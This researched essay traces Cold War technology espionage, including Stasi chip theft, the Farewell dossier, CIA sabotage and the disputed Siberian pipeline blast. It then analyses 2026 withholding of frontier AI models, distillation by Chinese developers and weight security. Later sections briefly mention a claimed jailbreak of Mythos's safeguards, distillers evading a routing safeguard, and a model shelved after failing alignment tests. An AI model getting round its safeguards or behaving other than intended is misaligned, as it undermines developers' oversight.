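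The draft tested the embargo explanation only indirectly, by checking whether espionage helped more in industries where East Germany imported much less than West Germany. If spying mainly replaced forbidden trade, it should have helped most in those industries, but it helped about equally in all of them. This is weak evidence against the embargo explanation, because East Germany's debts and shortage of Western currency also held down its imports. The test also measured how much the information helped, not how much of it the Stasi sought.

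The annual totals in SIRA suggest that the tighter controls after the invasion of Afghanistan did not sharply increase East German collection. The Stasi recorded an average of about 8,060 items a year in 1976–79 and 8,260 in 1980–83, an increase of 2 percent. The large rise came later, to 13,447 in 1987 and 15,658 in 1988.

Recruiting an informant can take years, so some of the later increase may have been a delayed response to the embargo. But the increase fits at least as well with East Germany's own industrial plans, since its leaders ordered a crash programme in 1986 to build an advanced memory chip. The totals also mix restricted and unrestricted material. Comparing SIRA's keywords with successive COCOM lists would probably settle the matter, but Glitz and Meyersson did not do this, and their study cannot separate the effect of an embargo from the demand for advanced technology.

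### The one-megabit chip

According to *GDR 1-megabit memory chip* (Marotz, 2021), the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party learned in 1977 that the country was up to nine years behind the world's best in microelectronics. The leadership responded with heavy investment and industrial espionage. Zatlin adds that espionage looked like the best way to modernise because the country owed money to the West and faced political obstacles to buying computer technology.

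Ronneberger became one of the main buyers. The Stasi had recruited him in 1965 after he killed a pedestrian while driving drunk, and the authorities dropped the charges. By the 1980s he was running a network of Western businessmen who delivered components in car boots, through station lockers or under false descriptions. He paid 30 to 80 percent more than the normal price for embargoed goods, so the embargo worked somewhat like a tax on those he could get.

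It also exposed him to losses that a lawful importer would not have faced. In 1984 he sent 15,855 pieces of silicon, worth about DM 660,000, across the border at night in a camper van. The driver stopped to sleep at a hotel in Erfurt, and a fire in the van destroyed nearly half the load.

Ronneberger's greatest success was a 1985 deal with Toshiba. For DM 25 million, the Japanese company supplied the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips, when East German plants were still struggling to make 64-kilobit ones. After Toshiba Machine's sales of propeller-milling machines became a scandal in 1987, Toshiba offered to return 95 percent of the money if the East Germans destroyed all evidence of the deal. Ronneberger made copies of the chip templates, then broke up the copies and dissolved them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched, and East Germany kept the originals.

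By then the government had moved on to a one-megabit chip, with four times the capacity. In 1986 it gave the job to a research centre in Dresden, which would work with the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena. That November Wolfgang Biermann of Zeiss applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of such a chip. His application received a number and a target year, much like an entry on the VPK's list.

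SIRA entries that Macrakis traced and Glitz and Meyersson quote record deliveries of chip technology from two sources in 1988. In May and June, a source called "Zelter" delivered a sample memory chip and information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits. Another source, "Joker", supplied the technology for the one-megabit chip on 3 September. Nine days later, the East German leader, Erich Honecker, received the finished prototype, the U61000, at a public ceremony. Joker's material arrived too late to have contributed much to the prototype, though it might have helped with production.

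Shortly before the ceremony, some of the staff swapped the original chip for a similar component, and one of them still has the original, according to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*. Jungle World, a German weekly, reports that officials unrolled metres of paper showing the circuit, and that people joked about the first computer chip one could walk around in.

East Germany never managed to mass-produce the chip. The Dresden centre made only small quantities, at about a hundred times the cost of the Western equivalent, which had already been in mass production for two years. When Mikhail Gorbachev saw the chip and asked when mass production would begin, his embarrassed hosts hurried him along.

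The 256-kilobit chip had gone little better, even with Toshiba's help. Each chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, and the party sold it to domestic factories for 17. A similar chip in Western Europe cost the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks. Engineers struggled to keep production rooms clean enough, and shortages elsewhere in the planned economy kept interrupting the work. Soviet attempts to copy chips had failed because of the same problems, which better espionage did not solve.

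In all, East Germany spent about DM 14 billion on microelectronics. Some of its apparent progress came from buying finished products. In 1985 Ronneberger negotiated for 50,000 memory chips from a South Korean manufacturer that would print an East German company's name on them. A colleague let slip to the Koreans that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo", although the chips also cost about half as much as the domestic version.

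### Whether theft weakened East German research

Macrakis argued that the spying ultimately failed even though the Stasi was very good at it. East Germany saved a great deal on research, but each delivery of documents made it more dependent on theft and weakened its scientists' drive to innovate. The secrecy that protected the spies also hindered science, which needs openness. Gudrais (2008), in *The Seductions of Snooping*, reports her view that a country that relies on copied technology can never lead, particularly in fast-moving fields such as computing, and that East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation.

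The patent figures support part of this. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer East German patents. By the draft's estimate, a rise of one standard deviation in the flow of information reduced applications by about half the average level, though the estimate is not very precise because it covers only 16 industries. Research may have fallen less than patenting, since engineers who adapt a Western design may do difficult work without producing anything they can patent. Still, a fall in applications is what one would expect if theft was replacing original research.

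The productivity results count against the stronger claim that East Germany would have been better off without the spying. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that, without it, extra patents from East German industry would have made up for only about a quarter of the lost benefit. This figure is uncertain because they found no firm link in their draft between East German patents and later productivity. They may also have missed some of the harm from spying if patents were a poor measure of research, or if scientific skill declined too slowly to show by 1989, when the study ends.

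Closing the science and technology sector would not have freed much money for laboratories either. The last head of East German foreign intelligence put the service's whole operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and DM 13.5 million a year. He had reason to make his service look cheap, and the figures may leave out a good deal, but they are tiny compared with the DM 14 billion that went into microelectronics. The government probably wasted more on the factories and research programmes it built to catch up with Western chips.

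Zatlin is sceptical for a different reason. He accepts that theft saved research costs but considers this irrelevant when the resulting chips cost so much to make. His verdict is fair for memory chips, but not for all of East German industry. When Glitz and Meyersson excluded computers and electronics, the estimated effect of an extra item shrank only slightly, from −0.049 to −0.043. The memory chip project was the most famous use of stolen technology but one of the least successful, and less glamorous industries seem to have made better use of what they received.

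Macrakis welcomed the statistical study. She told *Science* that it had put numbers on what she had already found by other means, according to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off—Until it Backfired, East German Spy Records Reveal* (2017). She thought the next step was to find out how individual companies had used the stolen technology. Her findings and the study's are compatible if her claim is that theft could not make East Germany a leader and the study's is that theft kept the country from falling further behind.

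German unification in 1990 abruptly cut East German companies off from their main source of new technology, just as they had to compete with Western firms that had decades of experience doing their own research. Many of the East German companies did badly, and Glitz and Meyersson left open how much past dependence on espionage was to blame.

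## The Western response and what Soviet and Russian collectors did next

Vetrov's papers included the requests that Soviet collectors had not yet filled, which made up about two-thirds of the VPK's list in any year. A government with the list knew what Line X officers would be eager to buy or steal next. Many entries named a Western company, which counterintelligence officers could then warn. Export officials could see which uncontrolled goods Soviet weapon designers wanted. Weiss also thought of supplying items on the list with faults built in.

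### Weiss's proposal

The usual response to a spy network was to identify its sources and then expel its officers. William Casey, the director of the CIA, wanted a more ambitious response, and his analysts had spent months on the problem, according to Oleson. Weiss, who had read the documents in the autumn of 1981, met Casey in January 1982 and proposed that American intelligence make its own versions of the products Line X was seeking. They would look genuine when they reached the Soviet Union and fail later.

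Weiss believed the plan would succeed even if a double agent exposed it. He reasoned that Soviet officials were suspicious and would start to question or reject everything Line X had collected, making even the genuine material useless. Any faults they didn't detect would damage Soviet industry directly.

This was too confident. Soviet engineers had no reason to distrust a diffusion furnace that had already run well for five years, so they would mainly have suspected recent and future deliveries. They could also test much of what they received. Exposure would also have seriously endangered Vetrov, who was still in Moscow handing over documents when Weiss made his proposal. If the KGB had found faulty goods that matched its secret requests, it would have looked for a leak in Directorate T.

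The plan also required Line X officers to stay at their posts, because they would collect the altered goods. The columnist William Safire, who had worked with Weiss in the Nixon administration, wrote in a 2004 column reprinted by the Taipei Times that Weiss had advised against deporting the officers.

President Reagan approved the plan. The CIA ran the overseas side and the FBI the domestic side, with help from the Defense Department. The CIA's project leader and his team compared Vetrov's papers with export licence applications and other intelligence to find openings, and American companies helped prepare the goods. Oleson repeats a story from the historian Derek Leebaert in which the president of Texas Instruments let Soviet collectors intercept one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam, after technicians had modified it to work properly for only the first few months.

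Casey kept the operation from Congress and from White House officials who favoured détente, including the chief of staff, James Baker. Some senior CIA officials were sceptical, and the team worked around them. This secrecy is one reason the operation is hard to check. Thomas Reed, who served with Weiss on the National Security Council staff, said nobody wrote memos recording the deliberations.

### What the Soviet Union received

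According to Weiss, doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also said the Pentagon planted misleading information about stealth aircraft, space defence and tactical aircraft.

The programme's existence is reasonably well established. *Aviation Week and Space Technology* reported on the flawed technology in 1986, Peter Schweizer gave further details in a 1995 book, and the CIA's journal published Weiss's account in 1996. The programme's results are much less certain. Weiss did not name the factories, date the failures or explain how the Americans learned of them, and he was describing the success of his own idea.

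Weiss's claim that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design is almost certainly wrong as he stated it. He apparently based it on a conversation with James Fletcher, who had headed NASA. But the Soviet leadership had approved the shuttle nearly six years before Weiss met Casey, and the spacecraft closely resembled the one NASA built. American officials may have planted bad data on some part of it, but they could not have supplied its basic design through this operation. In his list of altered products, Oleson adds that the Soviet shuttle never flew, but it flew in 1988.

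Participants also disagreed about whether the Soviets discovered the operation. Weiss wrote that they never detected it, but Reed wrote that they eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer tell which equipment was sound. If Weiss was right, the operation could not have produced the general distrust he had hoped for. Oleson reports that the American traitors Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen later gave Moscow hints about the operation, but his source is an online documentary, and Ames did not begin spying until 1985.

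Soviet officials could have read about the programme in *Aviation Week* in 1986. If Weiss predicted their reaction correctly, they should then have begun rejecting what their collectors brought in. No published evidence shows that they did, and the National Academies found that Soviet collection did not decline in the second half of the 1980s. Engineers may have tested new material more carefully, which would have slowed their work without reducing the amount collected.

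### The Siberian pipeline explosion

The most famous story about the operation appeared in Reed's 2004 memoir, *At the Abyss*. Soviet officials needed software to control the pumps, valves and compressors on a new gas pipeline from Siberia. The United States refused to let them buy it there, so the KGB sent someone to steal it from a Canadian supplier. The CIA learned of this from Vetrov's papers and altered the software with the Canadians' help.

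According to Reed, the software ran normally at first and then reset the pumps and valves to produce far more pressure than the pipe's joints and welds could stand. He called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space". American air defence officers feared it was a missile launch or a small nuclear device, until Weiss told his colleagues not to worry. Safire put the blast at three kilotons.

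The evidence for this story is poor, though if true it would be one of the clearest cases in which a refusal to sell led directly to a theft. In February 2004, the Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* noted that nobody had previously disclosed the sabotage. In 1996 Weiss had mentioned flawed turbines on a pipeline, but no software or explosion. He died in November 2003, three months before Reed's account became public, so he could not confirm or correct it. Reed said the CIA had approved publication of the details, but approval shows only that the agency did not object.

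Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, dismissed the story as rubbish. He did remember an explosion that April, about 50 kilometres from Tobolsk. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he said a government commission had blamed two construction faults. Workers had not put a bend in the pipe to let it expand and contract, and had not weighted it down in the marshy ground. On a warm day the pipe expanded and rose out of the swamp. When the temperature fell at night, it shrank and snapped, and the fire spread to a second pipeline 12 metres away.

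Pchelintsev said the blaze was huge but hurt nobody. Chelyabinsk lost its gas for a day while workers replaced the damaged sections. Neither pipeline was part of the export route to Western Europe, and he knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year.

A former KGB officer had an obvious reason to deny that the CIA had fooled his service. But his account is more specific than Reed's and explains why American satellites might have detected a large fire. The size of the fire is weak evidence of its cause, because a few kilometres of a big, high-pressure main hold enough gas to release as much energy as three kilotons of TNT when it burns.

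The dates are a bigger problem for Reed's account. He said in an interview that the blast happened in the summer of 1982, and Safire put it in June. Reed also said that the software worked for four or five months before it failed. But Weiss did not propose the operation until January 1982. Between then and June, the CIA would have had to alter the software, the KGB to steal it and Soviet technicians to install it, and it would then have had to run for several months. This timetable makes an explosion in April impossible and one in June nearly impossible.

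The National Security Archive's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) dates the blast to around Halloween, which would leave enough time but contradicts Reed's own date and Pchelintsev's memory of the year. The Archive, which collects declassified government records, had found no primary data or American documents on the explosion and relied largely on Reed. Some versions of the story place the sabotage on the new export pipeline to Western Europe, which was still under construction in 1982.

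Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found no press reports from 1982 confirming the explosion, although the press reported other Soviet pipeline accidents in the early 1980s. He concluded that the event "cannot be counted as a proven case of a successful logic bomb" (hidden code that causes damage later). Declassified Soviet accounts of computer sabotage do not mention the explosion either, according to an Inside Story article on Rid's book. Technical experts also thought such code would have been almost impossible to hide in the simple software of 1982.

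In his main text, Oleson treats the sabotage as fact and says it cost the Soviet Union billions of dollars in export earnings. He is more cautious in his notes, where he includes Rid's objections. He also cites an anonymous source there who said that an engineer had raised the pressure in a leaking pipeline until a passing train ignited the gas. This account closely resembles the 1989 disaster near Ufa, so the source may have confused the two events.

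Reed may have combined a real fire and a real deception programme into one story, perhaps because Weiss had told him the two were connected. The CIA could still hold records that prove the story, but the published evidence does not support it, and an ordinary accident explains the April fire.

### The expulsions

Casey sent his deputy to Europe to brief allied governments and intelligence services on Line X. Weiss credited these briefings with getting about 200 officers and sources expelled or exposed. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted 141 Soviets expelled from 25 countries in 1983, many of whom had jobs connected with the Ministry of Foreign Trade.

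The two figures measure different things. Weiss included officers whom Western services had identified but not expelled, as well as some of their sources. The Pentagon counted everyone expelled in a single year, some of whom probably had nothing to do with technology.

Oleson gives higher numbers. He says France expelled 47 people, other countries expelled another 150 Line X officers over the next year, and the KGB withdrew 200 more before anyone could arrest or expel them. These add up to 397, although the Pentagon put the number of Line X officers overseas at just under 300. The total could be right only if it included other kinds of officers or replacements who arrived after the first expulsions. The count of 141 is the safest, because it is for a specific year and does not assume that everyone expelled belonged to Line X.

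Vetrov's information also helped expose some KGB sources. Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer, had worked for the KGB since 1973 and passed on information about the Ariane rocket. Manfred Rotsch headed the planning department of the West German aircraft company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm and had supplied details of the Tornado fighter. Oleson also credits Vetrov with the arrest of Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, though Gerhardt worked for the GRU.

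Losing agents like Rotsch probably hurt the KGB more than losing officers. Moscow could send another engineer to pose as a trade official, but Rotsch had spent 17 years spying for it in a job that gave him access to military aircraft designs. New officers also had to work in countries whose security services now knew what to look for.

### Tighter controls

On 17 January 1983 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 75 (NSDD 75), which set out his policy towards the Soviet Union. It called for the United States to contain and reverse Soviet expansion, encourage change within the Soviet system, and negotiate agreements that served American interests. Its economic section stressed technology controls. Weiss wrote that reports from Vetrov, a KGB officer, had persuaded the drafters to emphasise these controls.

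There were other influences besides Vetrov. Two months earlier, Reagan had signed another directive, NSDD 66, after a long dispute with European allies over the Siberian gas pipeline and the imposition of martial law in Poland. It aimed to restrict Western economic support for Moscow and reduce Europe's dependence on Soviet gas. The administration had wanted a harder line on trade before it read Vetrov's documents, which gave it better evidence for that position and more detail about what to restrict.

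The clearest effect was on which goods were controlled. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Western governments had selectively expanded the COCOM list to deny the Soviet Union key items. Most of them also strengthened customs enforcement, screened scientific visitors from the Soviet bloc or warned companies about Soviet methods. The CIA set up a centre for intelligence on technology transfer, a subject that Weiss said had been among the intelligence agencies' lowest priorities but had suddenly gained importance.

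The new controls did not stop goods from passing through countries outside COCOM. The United States pressed those countries to block re-exports, but the National Academies found that diversion was continuing in 1990. Many of the governments lacked trained staff or imposed only small fines, and some did not regard the Soviet Union as a threat. The trade could also be very profitable.

### Whether collection fell

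Weiss said the expulsions caused Line X operations in Europe to collapse, and that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". Other accounts describe a collection effort that kept growing. These accounts and Weiss's mostly cover different years and different collectors, so they contradict each other less than they seem to.

| Source | Period covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
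| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Late 1970s and early 1980s, with figures probably ending in early 1982 | The list of requests grew by about 15 percent a year, and the KGB and GRU increased their efforts |
| Weiss | After the expulsions, mainly from 1983 | Line X collapsed in Europe |
| National Academies | 1985–90 | Collection continued unabated |

The Pentagon's figures probably came from Vetrov's papers. If so, they cannot show what effect the expulsions had, because he delivered his last documents about a year before the mass expulsions began. The Pentagon also inferred the increase in effort from the number of requests that collectors had filled, but that number could have risen because they were getting better at the work. Its prediction that they would fill more than 5,000 requests in 1981–85 was based on the early part of that period.

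For the years after the expulsions, the National Academies panel is a better guide than Weiss. Its members saw classified evidence, covered all the Soviet services and had not run an operation they might want to defend. They could not identify any overall change in Soviet and allied efforts to acquire military technology in the late 1980s. But they had no source comparable to Vetrov and might have missed a moderate fall. Their assessment also started from 1985, so it could have missed serious damage to Line X in 1983 and 1984 followed by a partial recovery.

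East German records, which are independent of Western estimates, show that the Stasi's deliveries of scientific and technical information did not collapse after 1983 and were much higher in 1987 and 1988 than at the start of the decade. Oleson reports that about half of Line X's material came from East European services, particularly those of East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Expelling Soviet officers from Paris or Bonn did not remove those services' informants.

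The GRU also escaped much of the damage. Weiss acknowledged that some military intelligence officers avoided exposure, and in several important defence industries the GRU had been filling more requests than the KGB. Smugglers working on commission did not depend on Line X officers in the West.

Weiss was therefore probably right that the expulsions badly damaged Line X in Western Europe, but wrong to treat this as the end of Soviet technology collection. In 1985 the Pentagon thought collection had become harder and more expensive for Moscow than ever before. It expected Soviet officials to respond by using more smugglers, East European officers and Third World traders, approaching Americans outside the United States, and trying to search Western databases directly from the Soviet Union.

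By 1990 smuggling and lawful purchases in countries outside COCOM accounted for most successful Soviet acquisitions. The expulsions may have contributed to this, but the National Academies panel gave other reasons. More of the technology that Soviet industry needed had civilian uses, and more countries could make it. A Soviet buyer could lawfully obtain a personal computer made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea even before COCOM decontrolled most such machines in 1990.

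The fall of the communist governments in Eastern Europe did more lasting harm to Soviet collection than the expulsions. East Germany's service disappeared, and the new governments of Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia partly disbanded theirs. The panel worried that some former employees of these services would carry on as freelancers.

Soviet collectors did not close the technological gap even while they kept their access. American officials judged the United States ahead in 13 of 20 militarily important fields in 1986 and in 15 of 20 in 1990, though by then the Soviet Union had also taken the lead in two. Weiss and others have suggested that the Farewell operation helped to end the Cold War. These comparisons fit that claim, but they would fit about as well if Soviet industry had simply kept having trouble using what the collectors obtained.

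### Russian procurement after 1991 and 2022

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the KGB's foreign intelligence arm became Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, which went on collecting science and technology. After COCOM closed in 1994, Russian companies could lawfully buy many of the computers and machine tools that their predecessors had smuggled, but covert collection continued. In December 2020 the Netherlands expelled two Russian diplomats it identified as SVR officers, one of whom had built a network of sources in the Dutch high-tech industry. He was interested in artificial intelligence, semiconductors and nanotechnology.

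Smuggling also continued after COCOM ended, because Russia's military still needed components that required an export licence. Alexander Fishenko's Houston company, Arc Electronics, claimed to make traffic lights while shipping microelectronics to Russian military and intelligence customers. American prosecutors charged him in 2012, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2016.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other allies restricted exports of chips to Russia, then widened the restrictions to many ordinary components and industrial machines. Russian buyers turned to intermediaries, much as Soviet buyers had done when the West restricted silicon. In January 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced Nikolay Goltsev to 40 months in prison for his part in sending millions of dollars' worth of electronics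 to Russia. His group had bought the parts through two Brooklyn companies and shipped them through countries including Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates. Investigators found some of the same types of component in Russian weapons captured in Ukraine.

In January 2025 Haas Automation, a Californian manufacturer of computer-guided machine tools, agreed to pay about $2.5 million to settle American findings that it had supplied parts to restricted customers in Russia and China. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer, who had worked for the Dutch chip companies ASML and NXP, to three years in prison for breaking sanctions. He had passed information about chip manufacture to a contact in Russia.

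As in the Soviet cases, Russian industry wanted foreign technology before the restrictions, which changed how it obtained it. Before 2022, it could buy many of the chips and machine tools it wanted openly. Arc's shipments and the SVR's work in the Netherlands both came before the wider ban. It is harder to tell whether the ban also increased covert demand, because the invasion that prompted it increased Russia's need for missiles and drones, and therefore for chips.

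The largest difference from the Soviet period is China's role as a supplier. COCOM's members made most of the world's advanced electronics and machine tools, and the Soviet Union had no friendly supplier that could match them. Russia can lawfully buy a wide range of Chinese machines and components, and it can get Western chips from traders in China and Hong Kong. It therefore has less need than the Soviet Union did to steal or smuggle ordinary industrial goods, although it still depends on Western designs for many of the chips in its weapons.

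## Withheld frontier AI models: which Cold War patterns apply

In 2026 American companies and the US government withheld some advanced AI models from everyone and others only from certain countries or customers, and they sometimes changed the rules within weeks. China worries them most, though War on the Rocks (2025) noted that Russia's intelligence services could steal AI secrets too.

### Forms of withholding in 2026

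The leading American developers do not offer their models in China. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed a much wider restriction on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it would need a licence to supply them to anyone abroad or any foreign person in the United States. An official said another company had claimed it could get round Mythos's safeguards ("jailbreak" it), and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release.

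Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer. Export rules are harder to apply to an online service than to physical goods. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned companies that they might need a way to stop foreign employees and the companies' automated systems from sending requests to a controlled model.

In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, Fortune (2026) reported.

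Anthropic has never put its Mythos model on general sale. It first offered Mythos to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The current version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic limits it to vetted security teams and life scientists, who must apply (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*). On 30 November, the company opened it to verified security teams in the American public sector through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

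Fable 5.2, which is on general sale, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but has safeguards that block or limit what it will do in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same way when it launched them in June. VKTR reported that software in Fable 5 flagged sensitive requests and passed them to an older model. Anthropic therefore sells the model to the public but withholds some uses of it.

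In June, government officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the first such request to an American company before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied. 2 News reported that about 20 customers initially received the model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

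Who now decides who gets access is less clear. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the government would have to explicitly approve the companies' lists of partners for their cybersecurity models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary.

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

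Companies also withhold what their models discover. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, says that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. Since two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third developer may well do so too. Secrecy is therefore more likely to give users time to switch to safer standards than to keep the methods from others permanently.

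### Distillation by Chinese developers

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

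The Chinese companies got access through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which let them evade the American companies' geographic restrictions. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and had made their work faster and cheaper.

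The agencies also said that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 had been out for at most about three months when they published this. Anthropic had built it to pass some suspected distillation requests to an older model, but if the agencies are right, this safeguard did not stop Moonshot.

The models that the agencies listed for DeepSeek and Moonshot had all been on sale or, like OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, free to download. Mythos was not among them. The advisory is therefore evidence that Chinese developers want American capabilities, but it provides little evidence about whether withholding a model makes them want it more.

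Like the 1985 white paper, the advisory comes from officials who wanted action and did not publish their evidence. It also contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have helped train the original R1, released in early 2025, though DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3.

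The American companies had already made similar accusations. According to Just Security, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic said it had disrupted more such efforts over the previous eight months, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). These companies are well informed because they can see the traffic, but they also compete with the companies they accuse.

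None of the six Chinese companies appears to have publicly answered the advisory in any detail, but the Chinese government has. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

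The commerce ministry's point about the technique is fair, and the US agencies also called distillation legitimate and useful in AI research. They objected to its scale, the disguised access and the violations of the terms of use. The ministry's reply did not settle whether the six companies had done these things.

The agencies said that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Farewell documents support a much stronger claim about the Soviet Union, where the VPK chose the targets, set the budgets and assigned the collectors. On the published evidence, the Chinese companies collected for themselves and Beijing allowed it. China may have a central list of requests, but nobody has made one public.

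### How well the companies guard their weights

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's supervision or some of its safeguards, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explained. People who distill a model work only from its answers, without access to the weights.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the results put both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues devised the scale at RAND, an American research institute. It rates how well a developer can protect its weights, by the kind of attacker it could probably stop:

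| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The leading state cyber services in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those services in their highest-priority operations |

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who thought the government should require much more of the companies.

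Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. An outside reviewer could miss defences that a company keeps quiet about, but Anthropic's risk report, published in August, supports the main conclusion. The company considered its security inadequate for its more capable models, and said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer could yet meet that standard.

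A break-in at OpenAI also suggests that the companies have ordinary weaknesses. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used an Anthropic model to get into OpenAI's systems, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). This is only indirect evidence of how hard model weights would be to steal, because access to some of a company's systems doesn't necessarily give access to its weights.

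Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works. Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the US financial regulator that people had applied for its jobs under false identities, and warned that governments might pressure employees after they joined.

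Rosen said stronger protection could slow research because the companies would need to isolate more of their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. American officials faced much the same tradeoff in the 1980s, when they considered screening the engineering databases that Soviet collectors were using.

Models that a developer never releases may need more protection than those it sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should protect capable internal models against leading state hackers, and notes that under OpenAI's safety framework such models may sometimes need extra security. A developer that shelves a model because it behaves badly still has the weights, and a thief could use them anyway.

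### Whether anyone has stolen a withheld model

There is no public evidence that a state has stolen the weights of a withheld model. This is somewhat reassuring, because several governments have had the motive and capable hackers for years. The Cipher Brief cites Chinese break-ins at Microsoft and the US State Department, and argues that China has strong reasons to steal withheld models.

But a successful theft might easily stay secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice. A government could run the stolen model inside an intelligence service without ever releasing it publicly. The Soviet programme ran for about a decade before Vetrov gave the West proof of it, and officials who suspected it earlier kept hearing that there was no evidence.

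Distillation, which is well documented, is a different kind of copying. It resembles what the Ryad designers did when they reproduced the way IBM's computers behaved without copying all the parts. The following table compares both kinds with the theft of a chip:

| | Copied chip | Distilled model | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the collector obtains | A sample to study | Answers to learn from | The model itself |
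| What the collector still needs | A circuit diagram, a factory and skilled staff | A model to train and the computers to train it | Computers to run it |
| What comes out | A similar chip, often late and expensive | An imitation, weaker in some areas | The same model |

A distiller needs the developer to keep selling the model, whereas a thief needs to succeed only once. But at Fable 5.2's current price of $40 per million output tokens, a billion tokens would cost $40,000, and subscriptions can reduce the cost. A rival that can get much of what it wants so cheaply, with little risk of arrest, has less reason to attempt a difficult theft.

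### Proxies in place of lawful purchase

When Soviet organisations could not buy something legally, they tried to get it covertly, and Chinese developers appear to have done the same. Their use of proxies is closer to diversion than to espionage, since a transfer station does for a Chinese developer roughly what Richard Mueller's dummy firms did for Soviet factories.

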